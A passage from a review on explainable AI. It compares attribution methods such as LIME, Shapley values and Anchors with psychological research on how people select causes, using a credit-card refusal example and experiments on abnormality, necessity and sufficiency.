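They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs. They tested whether they could use a feature's attribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

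The theorem requires flexible models, but overlapping features can make attributions fail even for very simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent some extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to groups, which is a better reason to group features than tidiness.

### Asking a narrower question

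Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then choosing a method that can answer it. The gradient reliably shows whether a smooth model is sensitive to a small enough change in one feature. For larger changes, they suggest running the model on many altered inputs and looking at the outputs.

They prove that this can detect whether a model depends on a feature, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The test never reports a dependence that doesn't exist, and it misses fewer real ones as the number of runs grows. However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting this over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

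The card applicant's question may take much less computation to answer. If she asks whether the lender would have accepted her with an account, one run of the model gives the answer, which is yes under Rule 1 and no under Rule 2. The same run also shows whether the missed payment alone was enough for a refusal. It was under Rule 2 but not under Rule 1. But if she only asks why the lender refused her, somebody still has to decide which of these questions she meant.

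## How people select causes

People answer open questions such as "why did the lender refuse her?" every day. A crash at a junction depends on both drivers crossing at the same moment, on neither being held up in traffic, and on the invention of the car. Yet Quillien and Lucas (2023) observe in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* that if one driver ran a red light, people say that driver caused the crash. Germund Hesslow called this "the problem of causal selection" in a chapter of *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (1988), edited by Denis Hilton.

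Somebody could know every fact about a forest fire, including that it needed both lightning and oxygen, and still have no reason to call the lightning more of a cause than the oxygen. Quillien and Lucas distinguish choosing among causes from deciding whether something was a cause at all, which rules out the colour of the trees but not the oxygen. The card applicant's question is only about choosing among causes.

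Philosophers mostly followed John Stuart Mill in thinking that only practical interests could settle which cause to select. Franklin-Hall (2015) argues in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* that a principled answer is possible. She proposes that good explanations balance abstraction (leaving out detail) against stability (continuing to hold when circumstances change). Psychologists have mostly studied which causes people name and what makes them name a different one.

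### Abnormal causes

The best-studied criterion is abnormality. Hilton and Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people look for the condition that sets a case apart from normal cases. People explain a forest fire by the match somebody dropped rather than by the oxygen in the air, because air normally contains oxygen. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) suggest in *Normality and actual causal strength* that oxygen would seem to be the cause if people struck matches all the time and fires broke out only on the few occasions when oxygen was present.

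Breaking a rule has a similar effect, even when people usually break it. In a story that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down a message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues later tried a version in which professors were also allowed to take pens. People were then less inclined to call the professor the cause, although his behaviour was the same and just as common.

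Icard and colleagues describe two more studies that separate rules from frequencies. In one, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them even though it was against the rules. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, although his behaviour was statistically normal. In the other, people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people who performed these acts had caused.

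Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that norms matter because they determine which alternatives people consider. People can easily imagine the professor leaving the pens alone, because that is what he should have done. The norm doesn't have to be moral. In another of their stories, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, so the red wire seems to be the cause.

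Icard and colleagues treat rarity and rule-breaking as a single quantity because both influence causal judgments in the same way, but leave open how people combine the two. For the card applicant, both factors favor the missed payment, which is rare and breaks an agreement to pay, over having no account, which is common and breaks no rule.

### Other grounds for choosing

A cause is abnormal if it differs from what normally happens, but a question may call for a different comparison. Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q happened. His example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most people with syphilis never develop. Syphilis explains why Jones developed paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, did not. It can't explain why Jones developed it and Doe did not, because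 Doe had syphilis too. The cause that meets Lipton's condition is still often abnormal, because people who don't state an alternative usually have the normal case in mind.

People also favour deliberate actions. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who studied causation in the law, observed that when we trace a harm back through its causes, we tend to stop at a voluntary human act. Control also matters. In experiments described in Miller's survey, people who imagined how a man who came home too late might have arrived in time tended to undo his decision to stop for a drink rather than the obstacles he met on the road. Control doesn't clearly separate the card applicant's two facts, because she might have been able to pay on time and to open an account.

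When people compare whole explanations, they tend to prefer the simpler one. In a study by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall, which Miller also covers, a woman is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. People preferred one explanation for all three symptoms, that she was pregnant, to a separate explanation for each. Tania Lombrozo later found that people chose a two-cause explanation over a one-cause explanation only when the evidence for the two-cause explanation was disproportionately strong. A preference for simplicity could explain why people would tell the card applicant one fact instead of two, but it doesn't explain which fact they would choose.

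The choice also depends on what the listener already knows. A bank clerk who has just found that the applicant has no account learns nothing from being told so. Rebecca Schweder argues that the beliefs of both the person asking and the person explaining determine which cases they compare the event with. The clerk and the applicant's husband could therefore need different explanations of the same refusal.

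### When either cause is enough

The evidence suggests that people's choice of cause depends on how the causes combine. If they always preferred abnormal causes, they would name the missed payment under both card rules.

In 2015, Kominsky and colleagues found that whether people see one event as a cause can depend on how likely another event was. In their story about a board game, Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin at the same time, and he wins only if the dice total is high enough and the coin lands heads. He rolls 12 and gets heads. In one version he needed a total above 2, which was almost certain, and in the other he needed a total above 11, which was unlikely. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed the unlikely total, although the coin's chances were the same in both versions. When the researchers changed the game so that either success was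 enough to win, the difference disappeared.

Icard and colleagues then asked about the cause whose normality changed. Their first experiment used four stories about two people, Billy and Suzy. In one, both enter a room with a motion detector, which takes two people to set off in some versions and only one in others. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy is allowed in the room in some versions and forbidden in others. Each of 480 Americans recruited online read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The second experiment had the same design and another 480 participants, but its stories made one event unlikely instead of forbidden.

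| Average agreement that the event was the cause | Abnormal event | Normal event |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden or allowed, both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Forbidden or allowed, either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely or likely, both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely or likely, either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When the outcome needed both causes, people gave the abnormal one higher ratings, an effect called abnormal inflation. When either cause was enough, they gave it lower ratings, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal deflation. Both effects were statistically significant in both experiments. Deflation was weaker, at less than one point on the scale, and even the normal cause got only a middling rating when the other cause would have been enough on its own. In the second experiment, 110 participants, almost a quarter of the total, were excluded for answering a question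 about the story wrongly, so some of these stories may have been hard to follow.

The reversal matters to a long dispute about why rule-breaking affects causal judgments. Several psychologists have argued that people call the professor the cause because they blame him, or because they take "caused" to mean "was responsible for". Blame can explain why Billy's rating rises when he breaks a rule and the detector needs two people, but it can't easily explain why his rating falls when the detector needs only one, since he has behaved just as badly. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may play a part. Rule-breakers' ratings rose less in the one story with a good outcome, in which Billy and Suzy get a car started, and people may be reluctant to credit a good result to somebody who behaved badly.

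### Weighing necessity against sufficiency

Icard and colleagues had predicted deflation from a formula that combines necessity, the idea behind reversing sets, with sufficiency. To assess necessity, they imagine changing only the cause and leaving everything else as it actually was. To assess sufficiency, they imagine keeping the cause and varying the background somewhat. They call this robust sufficiency, and a cause that worked only through a lucky combination of circumstances scores low on it.

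The formula comes from an imagined procedure. Somebody thinks about the event again and again, sometimes with the cause present and sometimes with it absent, in proportion to how normal its presence is. When the cause is absent, they check whether the outcome fails. When it is present, they let the other circumstances vary and check whether the outcome still occurs. The strength of the cause is the share of checks that succeed:

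strength(C) = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Under Rule 1, both of the card applicant's facts have a necessity of 1. Each fact's sufficiency is the refusal rate among applicants who share it, which is 0.8 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the missing account. The strength of the missed payment is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the strength of the missing account is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

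Under Rule 2, each fact has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so its strength equals its frequency, which is 0.10 for the missed payment and 0.80 for the missing account. The formula gives the rare fact the higher strength when the lender needs both facts, and the common fact the higher strength when either is enough.

The formula also reproduces the results with the coin and dice. Suppose the share of applicants with a missed payment rose to half. Under Rule 1, the strength of the missing account would rise from 0.28 to 0.60, although nothing about accounts had changed. Under Rule 2, it would stay at 0.80. Icard and colleagues found no earlier measure that could explain more than two of the three effects known at the time. One popular measure is the difference between the outcome's frequency with the cause and without it. In these simple cases, that difference doesn't depend on how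 common the cause is, so it can't produce abnormal inflation.

For a broken rule, P has to stand for normality in general, which has no obvious unit, so the formula can predict which way a judgment will move but not by how much. Icard and colleagues also say that their experiments didn't test whether people really go through the imagined procedure.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

Quillien and Lucas propose that people imagine many ways the event could have gone and judge how closely the cause and the outcome vary together across them. Their measure is the average effect of changing the cause on the outcome, rescaled by how much each varies. When nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, as in the card example, the measure equals the ordinary correlation between them.

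The result depends on which alternatives come to mind. Quillien and Lucas take their answer from earlier work by Lucas and Charles Kemp, who found that people tend to imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened. For each fact, people keep the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draw a new value according to how common it is:

P(imagining value x) = s × [1 if x is the actual value, otherwise 0] + (1 − s) × P(x)

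If s is 0, people ignore what actually happened and imagine applicants drawn at random from the population. Quillien and Lucas found that an s of 0.73 fitted their experiments best. At that value, nearly 76% of the imagined versions of the card applicant have missed a payment, compared with 10% of real applicants.

| Measure | Rule 1, missed payment | Rule 1, no account | Rule 2, missed payment | Rule 2, no account |
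|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correlation, s = 0 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, s = 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

All three rows give the same fact under each rule. For Rule 1 with s = 0, the correlation is high for the missed payment because most applicants have no account, so the lender's decision depends almost entirely on the payment. Under Rule 2, the decision depends almost entirely on the account because most applicants pay on time.

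With s = 0, the correlation does not depend on the individual case, a weakness it shares with information gain. If Rule 2 refuses an account holder solely because of a missed payment, the correlation for the missed payment is still 0.16. With s = 0.73, most of the imagined alternatives include the account, and the correlation rises to 0.86. The formula based on necessity and sufficiency gives 1.

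### Where the two models disagree

Simple cases with two causes rarely distinguish the models. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine earlier studies and found that both models fitted the data well. In one of those studies, people judged how much each state Joe Biden won had caused his victory in 2020.

When either cause is enough, the correlation for one cause depends on how common the other is, while the strength given by Icard's formula does not. The coin and dice results agree with Icard's formula on this point. With s = 0, the correlation for the missing account under Rule 2 would fall from 0.94 to 0.67 if half of all applicants missed a payment. Quillien and Lucas report that larger experiments by Adam Morris and colleagues support the correlation's prediction, because people rated a cause higher when the alternative was unlikely. The earlier studies may have missed the effect because they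 compared only a few conditions.

Quillien and Lucas designed games to distinguish the models more clearly. In the first, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins if at least three are coloured. One ball in ten is coloured in two of the urns, and nine in ten are coloured in the other two. After playing ten rounds, participants saw somebody draw four coloured balls. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that the player won because of each draw.

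None of the four draws was necessary, since the other three would have been enough. Icard's formula therefore gives the likely draws higher scores. The correlations are higher for the unlikely draws, because a player usually gets both of the likely balls and then needs one more. Participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 on average and the likely ones 5.35. Only 37 people took part, but the correlation model makes this prediction for every value of s that Quillien and Lucas tried, so they couldn't have obtained it by adjusting the model to the data.

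In the second pair of games, the player needed two coloured balls from three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. When the player drew three coloured balls, participants rated the 50% urn highest, at 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn. The correlation model can explain this result, because a player usually draws a coloured ball from the 95% urn and not from the 5% urn, so winning usually depends on the 50% urn. A general preference for either rare or common causes can't explain it.

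When the player instead missed with the 95% urn and won with the other two, people rated the 5% urn higher than the 50% one, at 7.65 against 6.36. The rules and the chances were the same, and only what happened in the round differed. If people ignored the actual outcome when imagining alternatives, they should still have rated the 50% urn higher, so this is good evidence that they start from the actual case. These figures come from the 191 and 197 participants who also passed a test on probability, and including the others didn't change the pattern.

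The third study was less favourable to the correlation model. The player needed at least one orange ball and one purple ball. One urn gave an orange ball 95% of the time, and two others gave a purple ball 90% and 5% of the time. Both models correctly predicted how the 545 participants would rank the draws within each round. Across the two rounds, however, the five average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions of Icard's formula and 0.80 with those of Quillien and Lucas's correlation model. On a measure of fit based on individual ratings, the two models were almost equal. Five averages are too few to show which model is better, but the result counts against treating either formula as settled.

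*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tests a third model, the Exogenous Sampler, in a more realistic situation where causes only make their effects more likely, and some act directly while others act through a chain of events. The new model did as well as the leading ones and also specifies the mental steps that produce the judgments. However, all of the models shared a failure in this experiment.

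### What selection is for

Quillien and Lucas, following several philosophers and psychologists, suggest that leaving most causes out of an explanation is useful because it picks out those that would have the same effect in other situations. Oxygen is often present without a fire, so knowing about it is little help in predicting or preventing the next one. This would explain why people consider several alternatives at once. If we only imagine the same forest without oxygen, oxygen seems as important as lightning. We have to imagine other days, without lightning, to find out that oxygen alone doesn't start a fire.

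A listener can also infer how causes combine from the one a speaker selects. Suppose the card applicant knows how common each fact is and hears only one reason, from somebody who selects causes in the usual way. "You missed a payment" suggests that the lender needed both facts, while "you have no account" suggests that either was enough. If she heard both reasons, she couldn't tell which rule the lender used.

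Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, tested whether people can learn a hidden rule from explanations that select particular causes. Their game had four urns, A, B, C and D, with a 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% chance of giving a coloured ball. Under the hidden rule, a player won by drawing coloured balls from both A and D, or one from C. The 298 participants saw ten rounds, which contained only four different combinations of balls, and then predicted the result of all 16 possible combinations.

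One group saw only the draws and the results. A second group also read an explanation of each round, such as "you won because you drew a coloured ball from urn C". Each explanation named the cause that both Icard's formula and the correlation model ranked highest. A third group read explanations that were also true but named causes that neither model ranked highest.

| Group | Average correct predictions out of 16 |
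|---|---|
| Results and selected causes | 12.76 |
| Results only | 11.93 |
| Results and other true causes | 11.01 |

The selected causes helped people, but the other true causes made them do worse than they did with no explanation. The second result is more striking because these participants had strictly more information than those who saw only the results. A natural interpretation is that listeners expect a speaker to name the most important cause, so a true but unusual choice misleads them.

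Navarre and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated ideal learner, which considered all 65,536 rules that four urns allow and preferred simple ones. After the four different rounds, it ranked the true rule 67th if it had seen only the results, 14th if it had also seen the selected causes, and around 952nd if it had seen the other causes instead. The simulation assumed that the explainer chose causes according to the correlation model, so unusual choices were bound to mislead the learner.

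The benefit was modest, at less than one extra correct prediction out of 16. Many participants in the first two groups settled on the simpler rule that only urn C mattered, which correctly predicts the outcome for 14 of the 16 combinations. The experiment shows that causes of the kind people select can help others learn, but the explanations came from the two models, and explanations from people might have had a larger or smaller effect.

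### Selecting causes when some facts are unknown

In all of these experiments, participants knew everything that had happened. In everyday life, people often have to work that out before they can explain it. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley gave 284 people stories that revealed only some of the causes. In one story, a contestant on a cookery show makes a main course and a dessert. In some versions, one dish is enough to pass if the judges like it. In others, the contestant must finish both and the judges must like both. Participants learned which dishes the contestant finished and whether the contestant passed, but not which dishes the judges liked. They also learned how often each of these things usually happened. They then chose one event as the explanation.

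Participants named an event they had to infer, such as the judges liking the dessert, in 61% of their choices, more often than predicted by a model that combines inference with the correlation measure. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may want to save the listener the trouble of making the same inference. The experiment didn't test this explanation, though it fits the principle of telling listeners what they don't already know.

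When the contestant finished both dishes and passed, people who named one of the visible events tended to choose the rarer one, even in the versions where one dish was enough. The correlation model predicts this apparent exception to the reversal that Icard and colleagues found. Each dish counted only if the contestant finished it and the judges liked it, so each route to success required two things, and the model predicts that people will favor the rarer of the two.

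The model did less well on the data as a whole. Droop and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that left out causal selection and, among the events that could have contributed, favoured those most likely to have happened. The simpler version fitted better, correlating at 0.78 with people's average choices, compared with 0.74 for the full model. The full model gave too much weight to visible events and often made wrong predictions when the contestant failed. People evidently selected causes by some pattern, but the formula that worked for urns and coloured balls did not fully describe it.

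A 2026 manuscript, *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution*, reports a further experiment with 215 participants. The experiment again hid some of the facts, which participants could sometimes work out fully or partly from the outcome, and it varied how rare each cause was. This time participants showed the familiar reversal, selecting the rarer cause when the effect needed both and the more common one when either was sufficient. They also used the available evidence to infer what they couldn't see. Several versions of the researchers' model reproduced the broad pattern of choices. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people balance several considerations when they explain an event without knowing all the facts.

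## Where the methods and people choose differently

Experiments on causal selection suggest which fact people would give the card applicant as the reason for her refusal, although they used other stories. The closest match is a game in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), where Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one version, he wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the first box and a blue ball from the second, as in Rule 1. In the other, either ball is enough, as in Rule 2. The researchers varied the chance of each ball from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, so their 100 combinations include 10% paired with 80%, the frequencies of the applicant's two facts.

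People rated a rare green ball as more of a cause than a common one when Joe needed both balls, and as less of a cause when either ball was enough. This is the same reversal that Icard and colleagues found. By analogy, people will probably name the missed payment under Rule 1 and the missing account under Rule 2. The table compares these expected choices with the methods' choices. The brackets give the missed payment's score, then the missing account's.

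| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging by similar experiments | missed payment | missing account |
| LIME, population samples | missed payment (0.8, 0.1) | missing account (0.2, 0.9) |
| LIME, nearby samples | tie (1, 1) | tie (0, 0) |
| Shapley values, population reference | missed payment (0.81, 0.11) | tie (0.09, 0.09) |
| Shapley values, fixed reference | tie (0.5, 0.5) | tie (0.5, 0.5) |
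| Integrated Gradients, simplest formulas | tie (0.5, 0.5) | tie (0.5, 0.5) |
| Anchors | both facts together | missing account |
| Reversing sets | either fact alone | both facts together |
| Information gain | missed payment (0.330, 0.027) | missing account (0.030, 0.586) |
| Pointwise information | missed payment (3.32, 0.32) | tie (0.29, 0.29) |
| Information difference | missed payment (3.32, 0.32) | tie (0, 0) |
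| Weight of evidence | missed payment (3.83, 0.25) | no finite value |
| L2X, limited to one feature | missed payment | tie |
| Information Pursuit | missed payment, then missing account | missing account |

Most methods that compare the applicant with the population rank the missed payment first under Rule 1. Under Rule 2, only information gain, Anchors, Information Pursuit and LIME with population samples select the missing account, as people are expected to.

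### What produces the matches

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, argues that people look for "portable" causes, which would bring about the outcome in many different circumstances. This idea underlies the correlation model of human judgment, which is closely related to LIME's coefficients. With population samples, a coefficient is the average effect of a fact on the refusal rate. Multiplying it by the fact's standard deviation and dividing by the decision's gives the correlation between them. Under Rule 2, the missed payment's coefficient of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.384 = 0.16, and the missing account's 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.384 = 0.94. Information gain also measures how closely the decision varies with a fact across applicants, so it ranks the facts in the same order.

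Anchors makes the same choice as people under Rule 2 for another reason. When either fact is enough, it selects the one that covers more applicants. Icard's formula also favours the more common fact in that case.

Shapley values and pointwise information score a fact by how far it moves the probability of refusal from that of the average applicant. The rare fact moves it much further than the other fact under Rule 1, but both move it equally far under Rule 2, regardless of how many other applicants share them.

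### Why two features prove little

Under Rule 1, LIME gives the missed payment 0.8 no matter how many applicants missed one, whereas people's ratings of Joe's green ball depended on how common green balls were. But with two independent yes-or-no features, as in the card example, LIME still always ranks the rarer fact first, so two such features are too few to show whether a method selects causes as people do.

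The difference appears when there is a third feature. In one of Quillien and Lucas's games, a player drew from three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of getting a coloured ball, and needed two coloured balls to win. We can treat the game as a model, use the urns' chances as the reference population, and see which draw each method ranks first.

| | All three balls coloured | Only the 95% urn missed |
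|---|---|---|
| People | 50% urn | 5% urn |
| LIME, population samples | 50% urn | 50% urn |
| Information gain | 50% urn | 50% urn |
| Shapley values, population reference | 5% urn, narrowly | 5% urn |
| Pointwise information | 5% urn, narrowly | 5% urn, narrowly |

None of these methods matches people's choices in both rounds. LIME and information gain rank the same urn first regardless of what happened in the round. Shapley values and pointwise information rank the 5% urn first in both rounds because drawing a ball from it raises the chance of winning the most, from 50% to 97.5%. Drawing a ball from the 50% urn raises it only to about 95%.

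The prediction for people under Rule 1 is also less certain than the table suggests, because most experiments ask only about single causes. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) found that people also treat a pair of events as a possible cause in its own right. Their judgments of a pair depended on how likely the events were and weren't simply a combination of their judgments of each event. Existing models predicted most of these judgments but missed some, particularly for negative outcomes.

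Under Rule 1, the correlation model gives the pair of facts about the card applicant a score of 1, because the lender refuses exactly the people with both. That is higher than the 0.88 for the missed payment alone when the model draws alternatives from the whole population. People who can name two causes might therefore give both facts, as Anchors does. Under Rule 2, the pair scores only 0.14, so the missing account still scores highest.

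Even the best models of human judgment predict people's ratings less well when either cause alone is enough. Quillien compared several models with ratings collected by Morris and colleagues. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average ratings when Joe needed both balls, but at 0.64 when he needed only one. Agreement with a model under Rule 2 is therefore weaker evidence of agreement with people.

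The order of events can matter too. Suppose the lender's program applies Rule 2 by checking payments first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to refuse. It would never look at our applicant's account entry, so people would probably say the missed payment caused the refusal. None of the results in the table would change, because the program makes the same decisions as before. Quillien acknowledges that his own measure fails in a similar way. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock breaks it first, the measure still gives Billy's rock some of the credit.

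### Broken rules

The methods' scores depend only on the model's outputs and how common the facts are. If the model used another fact true of 10% of applicants in place of the missed payment, such as a surname beginning with S, every score would stay the same. People would probably see a difference, because missing a payment breaks an agreement.

Suppose instead that 80% of applicants had missed a payment and only 10% had no account. LIME with population samples, Shapley values with the population reference and information gain would all switch to the missing account under Rule 1. People might still choose the missed payment. In Knobe and Fraser's story about the receptionist's pens, participants named the professor who broke the rule, even though professors usually took pens.

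Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, question whether the frequency of an act in the population matters in such cases. They varied the pen story in six online studies. In one, 151 people read versions in which most professors or most assistants did or didn't take pens, and the difference had no significant effect on their ratings. The person's own habits did matter, but people were more inclined to say that somebody had caused the problem if he took pens regularly, which is the opposite of what abnormality would predict. They even gave higher causal ratings to an assistant who usually took pens than to a professor who rarely did, although only the professor was breaking a rule. A study of 760 people that varied both kinds of frequency found the same pattern.

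Sytsma and colleagues suggest that people use "caused" here to say who was responsible, and that someone who often does a risky thing is more responsible when it goes wrong. On that view, people would care less about what share of applicants miss payments than about whether this applicant often pays late.

This conflicts with a result from Icard and colleagues. In one of their stories, a budget committee approved a professor's request for computers, and people rated the approval as more of a cause when the committee almost never approved requests. But nobody needs to be held responsible for new computers, so responsibility may matter less in that story. A missed payment seems more like the pen story, which is a reason to doubt that people would treat it like one of Joe's green balls.

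### High scores and abnormality

In *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024) assume that importance scores already measure abnormality: "identifying abnormal events corresponds to deviant or higher feature importance values". They don't test this claim, and their own example counts against it. An image classifier gave a street photograph a 52% chance of showing a parking lot. They removed one kind of object at a time, recorded the new probability, and rescaled the results to scores from 0 to 10. Removing the cars lowered the probability to 17%, so the cars got the highest score, 10, even though cars are normal in a parking lot.

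The card example also contradicts the claim. Under Rule 2, LIME with population samples scores the common fact far above the rare one. An unusual fact can even score zero, as an applicant's 29 February birthday would, because neither rule uses birthdays.

The claim is partly true for Shapley values, since in a linear model a value further from the average gets a larger score. But a steep slope also raises the score, so the reader can't tell whether a high score comes from an unusual value or from an ordinary value of a feature that the model weights heavily.

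A separate measure of abnormality would therefore be needed. Miller treats identifying abnormal events in a causal chain as an additional ability that could help a system give better explanations. *Selective Explanations* (2023) defines abnormality by what the recipient would find surprising. A loan officer and a first-time borrower could then disagree about which entry in the same file is abnormal, even though each entry's score is the same for both.

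### Informative facts and causes

Under Rule 2, distance from a branch had more information gain than the missed payment, although the rule ignores distance. People who know how the lender decides would presumably not call distance a cause of the refusal.

Even an attribution that ignores distance leaves out causes people might want to know about. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that interventional scores explain the program and disregard how features affect one another in the world. Suppose a model uses both employment and payment history, and losing a job makes people miss payments. The interventional form credits the job loss only with its direct effect on the score. The paper's alternative also credits it with its effect through missed payments, but requires someone to supply the causal relationships. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) states outright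 that ordinary SHAP scores have no causal semantics.

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, tested whether people prefer informative or causal explanations. They studied explanations of a person's behaviour, not of a model's decision. They showed 41 Americans animations of a player searching boxes for keys that opened the doors to a treasure chest. The study used three versions of each of six maps, for 18 scenarios in total, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 21. After each animation, participants ranked three statements by how likely they would be to use each one to describe the player's beliefs.

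If the player walks to box 1, for example, it seems natural to say that she thinks it contains a blue key. It may be almost certain that she also believes box 2 is empty, and this could be new to a listener, but it is a poor explanation of why she went to box 1.

Ying and colleagues scored each statement in three ways. Accuracy was the probability that it was true, given what the player had done. Informativeness was how much a listener would learn from it if they could see the scene but hadn't inferred anything from the player's moves. Causal relevance combined the belief's necessity, sufficiency and normality, as in Icard's formula, but they multiplied the two parts that the formula adds.

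| Score | Correlation with people's average rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 |
| Informativeness | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativeness | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.82 |

Causal relevance predicted the rankings best, and adding the other two scores barely improved the predictions. But its advantage over accuracy and informativeness combined is less decisive than it looks, because the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.81. In many scenarios both favoured the same statement, so we can't tell from those scenarios whether people were following causal relevance or the other two scores. The researchers also chose the weights in each model to maximise the correlations they reported.

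Two aspects of the design probably weakened the rival scores. The researchers used only plausible statements, so accuracy could do little to distinguish them. The instructions also mentioned no particular listener, so people may have had less reason to be informative than they would in a conversation. Informativeness depends on who is listening, and when the researchers assumed a listener who couldn't see the scene at all, the correlation for accuracy and informativeness fell from 0.68 to 0.54. The result supports the idea that people want causes, but it comes from one kind of puzzle and doesn't show how people would rank the features of a credit model.

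### Readers who take features for causes

If people expect an explanation to name causes, they may read causation into explanations that only show what a model uses. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested this with a story about a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. Some of the story's nine features plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, or are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

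One group of participants heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read an explanation for each feature, for example, that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with the feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

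In the first experiment, with 93 people, those who read the explanations recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups did. But they didn't rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the prediction did. The explanations seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise a salary, but not their beliefs about what is correlated with it. The explanations had no significant effect for the degree or for the choice between public and private sector, which people already recommended without an explanation.

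The effect was small, so Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found it again. Half of the participants also read a note. For those who received explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not what causes a higher salary. With the note, their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. A short warning may therefore prevent much of the misunderstanding, at least on a familiar subject and when people read it just before they answer.

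The card applicant is less likely to be misled than Tom, because her explanation describes the lender's decision, which is what she wants to change. Tom wants to change his salary, but the explanations describe only a prediction of it.

### What the listener knows and can change

A score doesn't depend on what the listener already knows. Shapley values with the population reference are the same for a bank clerk who knows the applicant has no account as for somebody who knows nothing about her. Restricting the reference to people without an account would correct this. Under Rule 2, both facts would then score zero, because the clerk already knows a sufficient reason for the refusal. But somebody has to find out what the clerk knows before choosing that reference.

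Scores also don't reflect what the listener can change. Under Rule 1, Shapley values with the population reference favour the missed payment, although of the two facts, the applicant can still change only the missing account. People sometimes consider control, as in the experiments on the man who came home late. But the main models of causal selection use only normality and how causes combine, so agreement with them doesn't guarantee useful advice.

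### Whether human selection is the right standard

Researchers disagree about how much these mismatches matter. Some argue that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it. Mittelstadt and colleagues write that a feature's relevance depends on the recipient's interests and expectations as well as its "statistical weight". They think approximate models such as LIME's can help experts who know where the approximation fails, but doubt that these models help people affected by a decision. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that clinicians need to know which symptoms are critical for a positive diagnosis as well as which features are relevant to the model's decision.

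An explanation made to suit its reader can hide a model's errors. In the LIME paper's newsgroup example, an explanation that included the words "Posting" and "Host" showed that a classifier relied on something unrelated to religion. If the explanation had included only words that readers consider relevant to Christianity or atheism, they would have seen a sensible list and trusted a bad model. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that somebody who wants to discourage a complaint can choose an explanation that makes an unjustifiable decision look reasonable, for instance by citing a postcode that stands in for a legally protected characteristic. They propose letting people question an explanation and contest the decision.

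Part of the disagreement comes from treating human selection as a single standard. *Selective Explanations* separates relevance from abnormality. For a model that classifies reviews, selecting by relevance would show the words a person considers useful for judging sentiment, while selecting by abnormality would show the words that person didn't expect the model to use. In the newsgroup example, a relevance filter would remove "Posting", but an abnormality filter would put it near the top. The objection is therefore strong against explanations that leave out whatever seems odd, but not against every use of human criteria.

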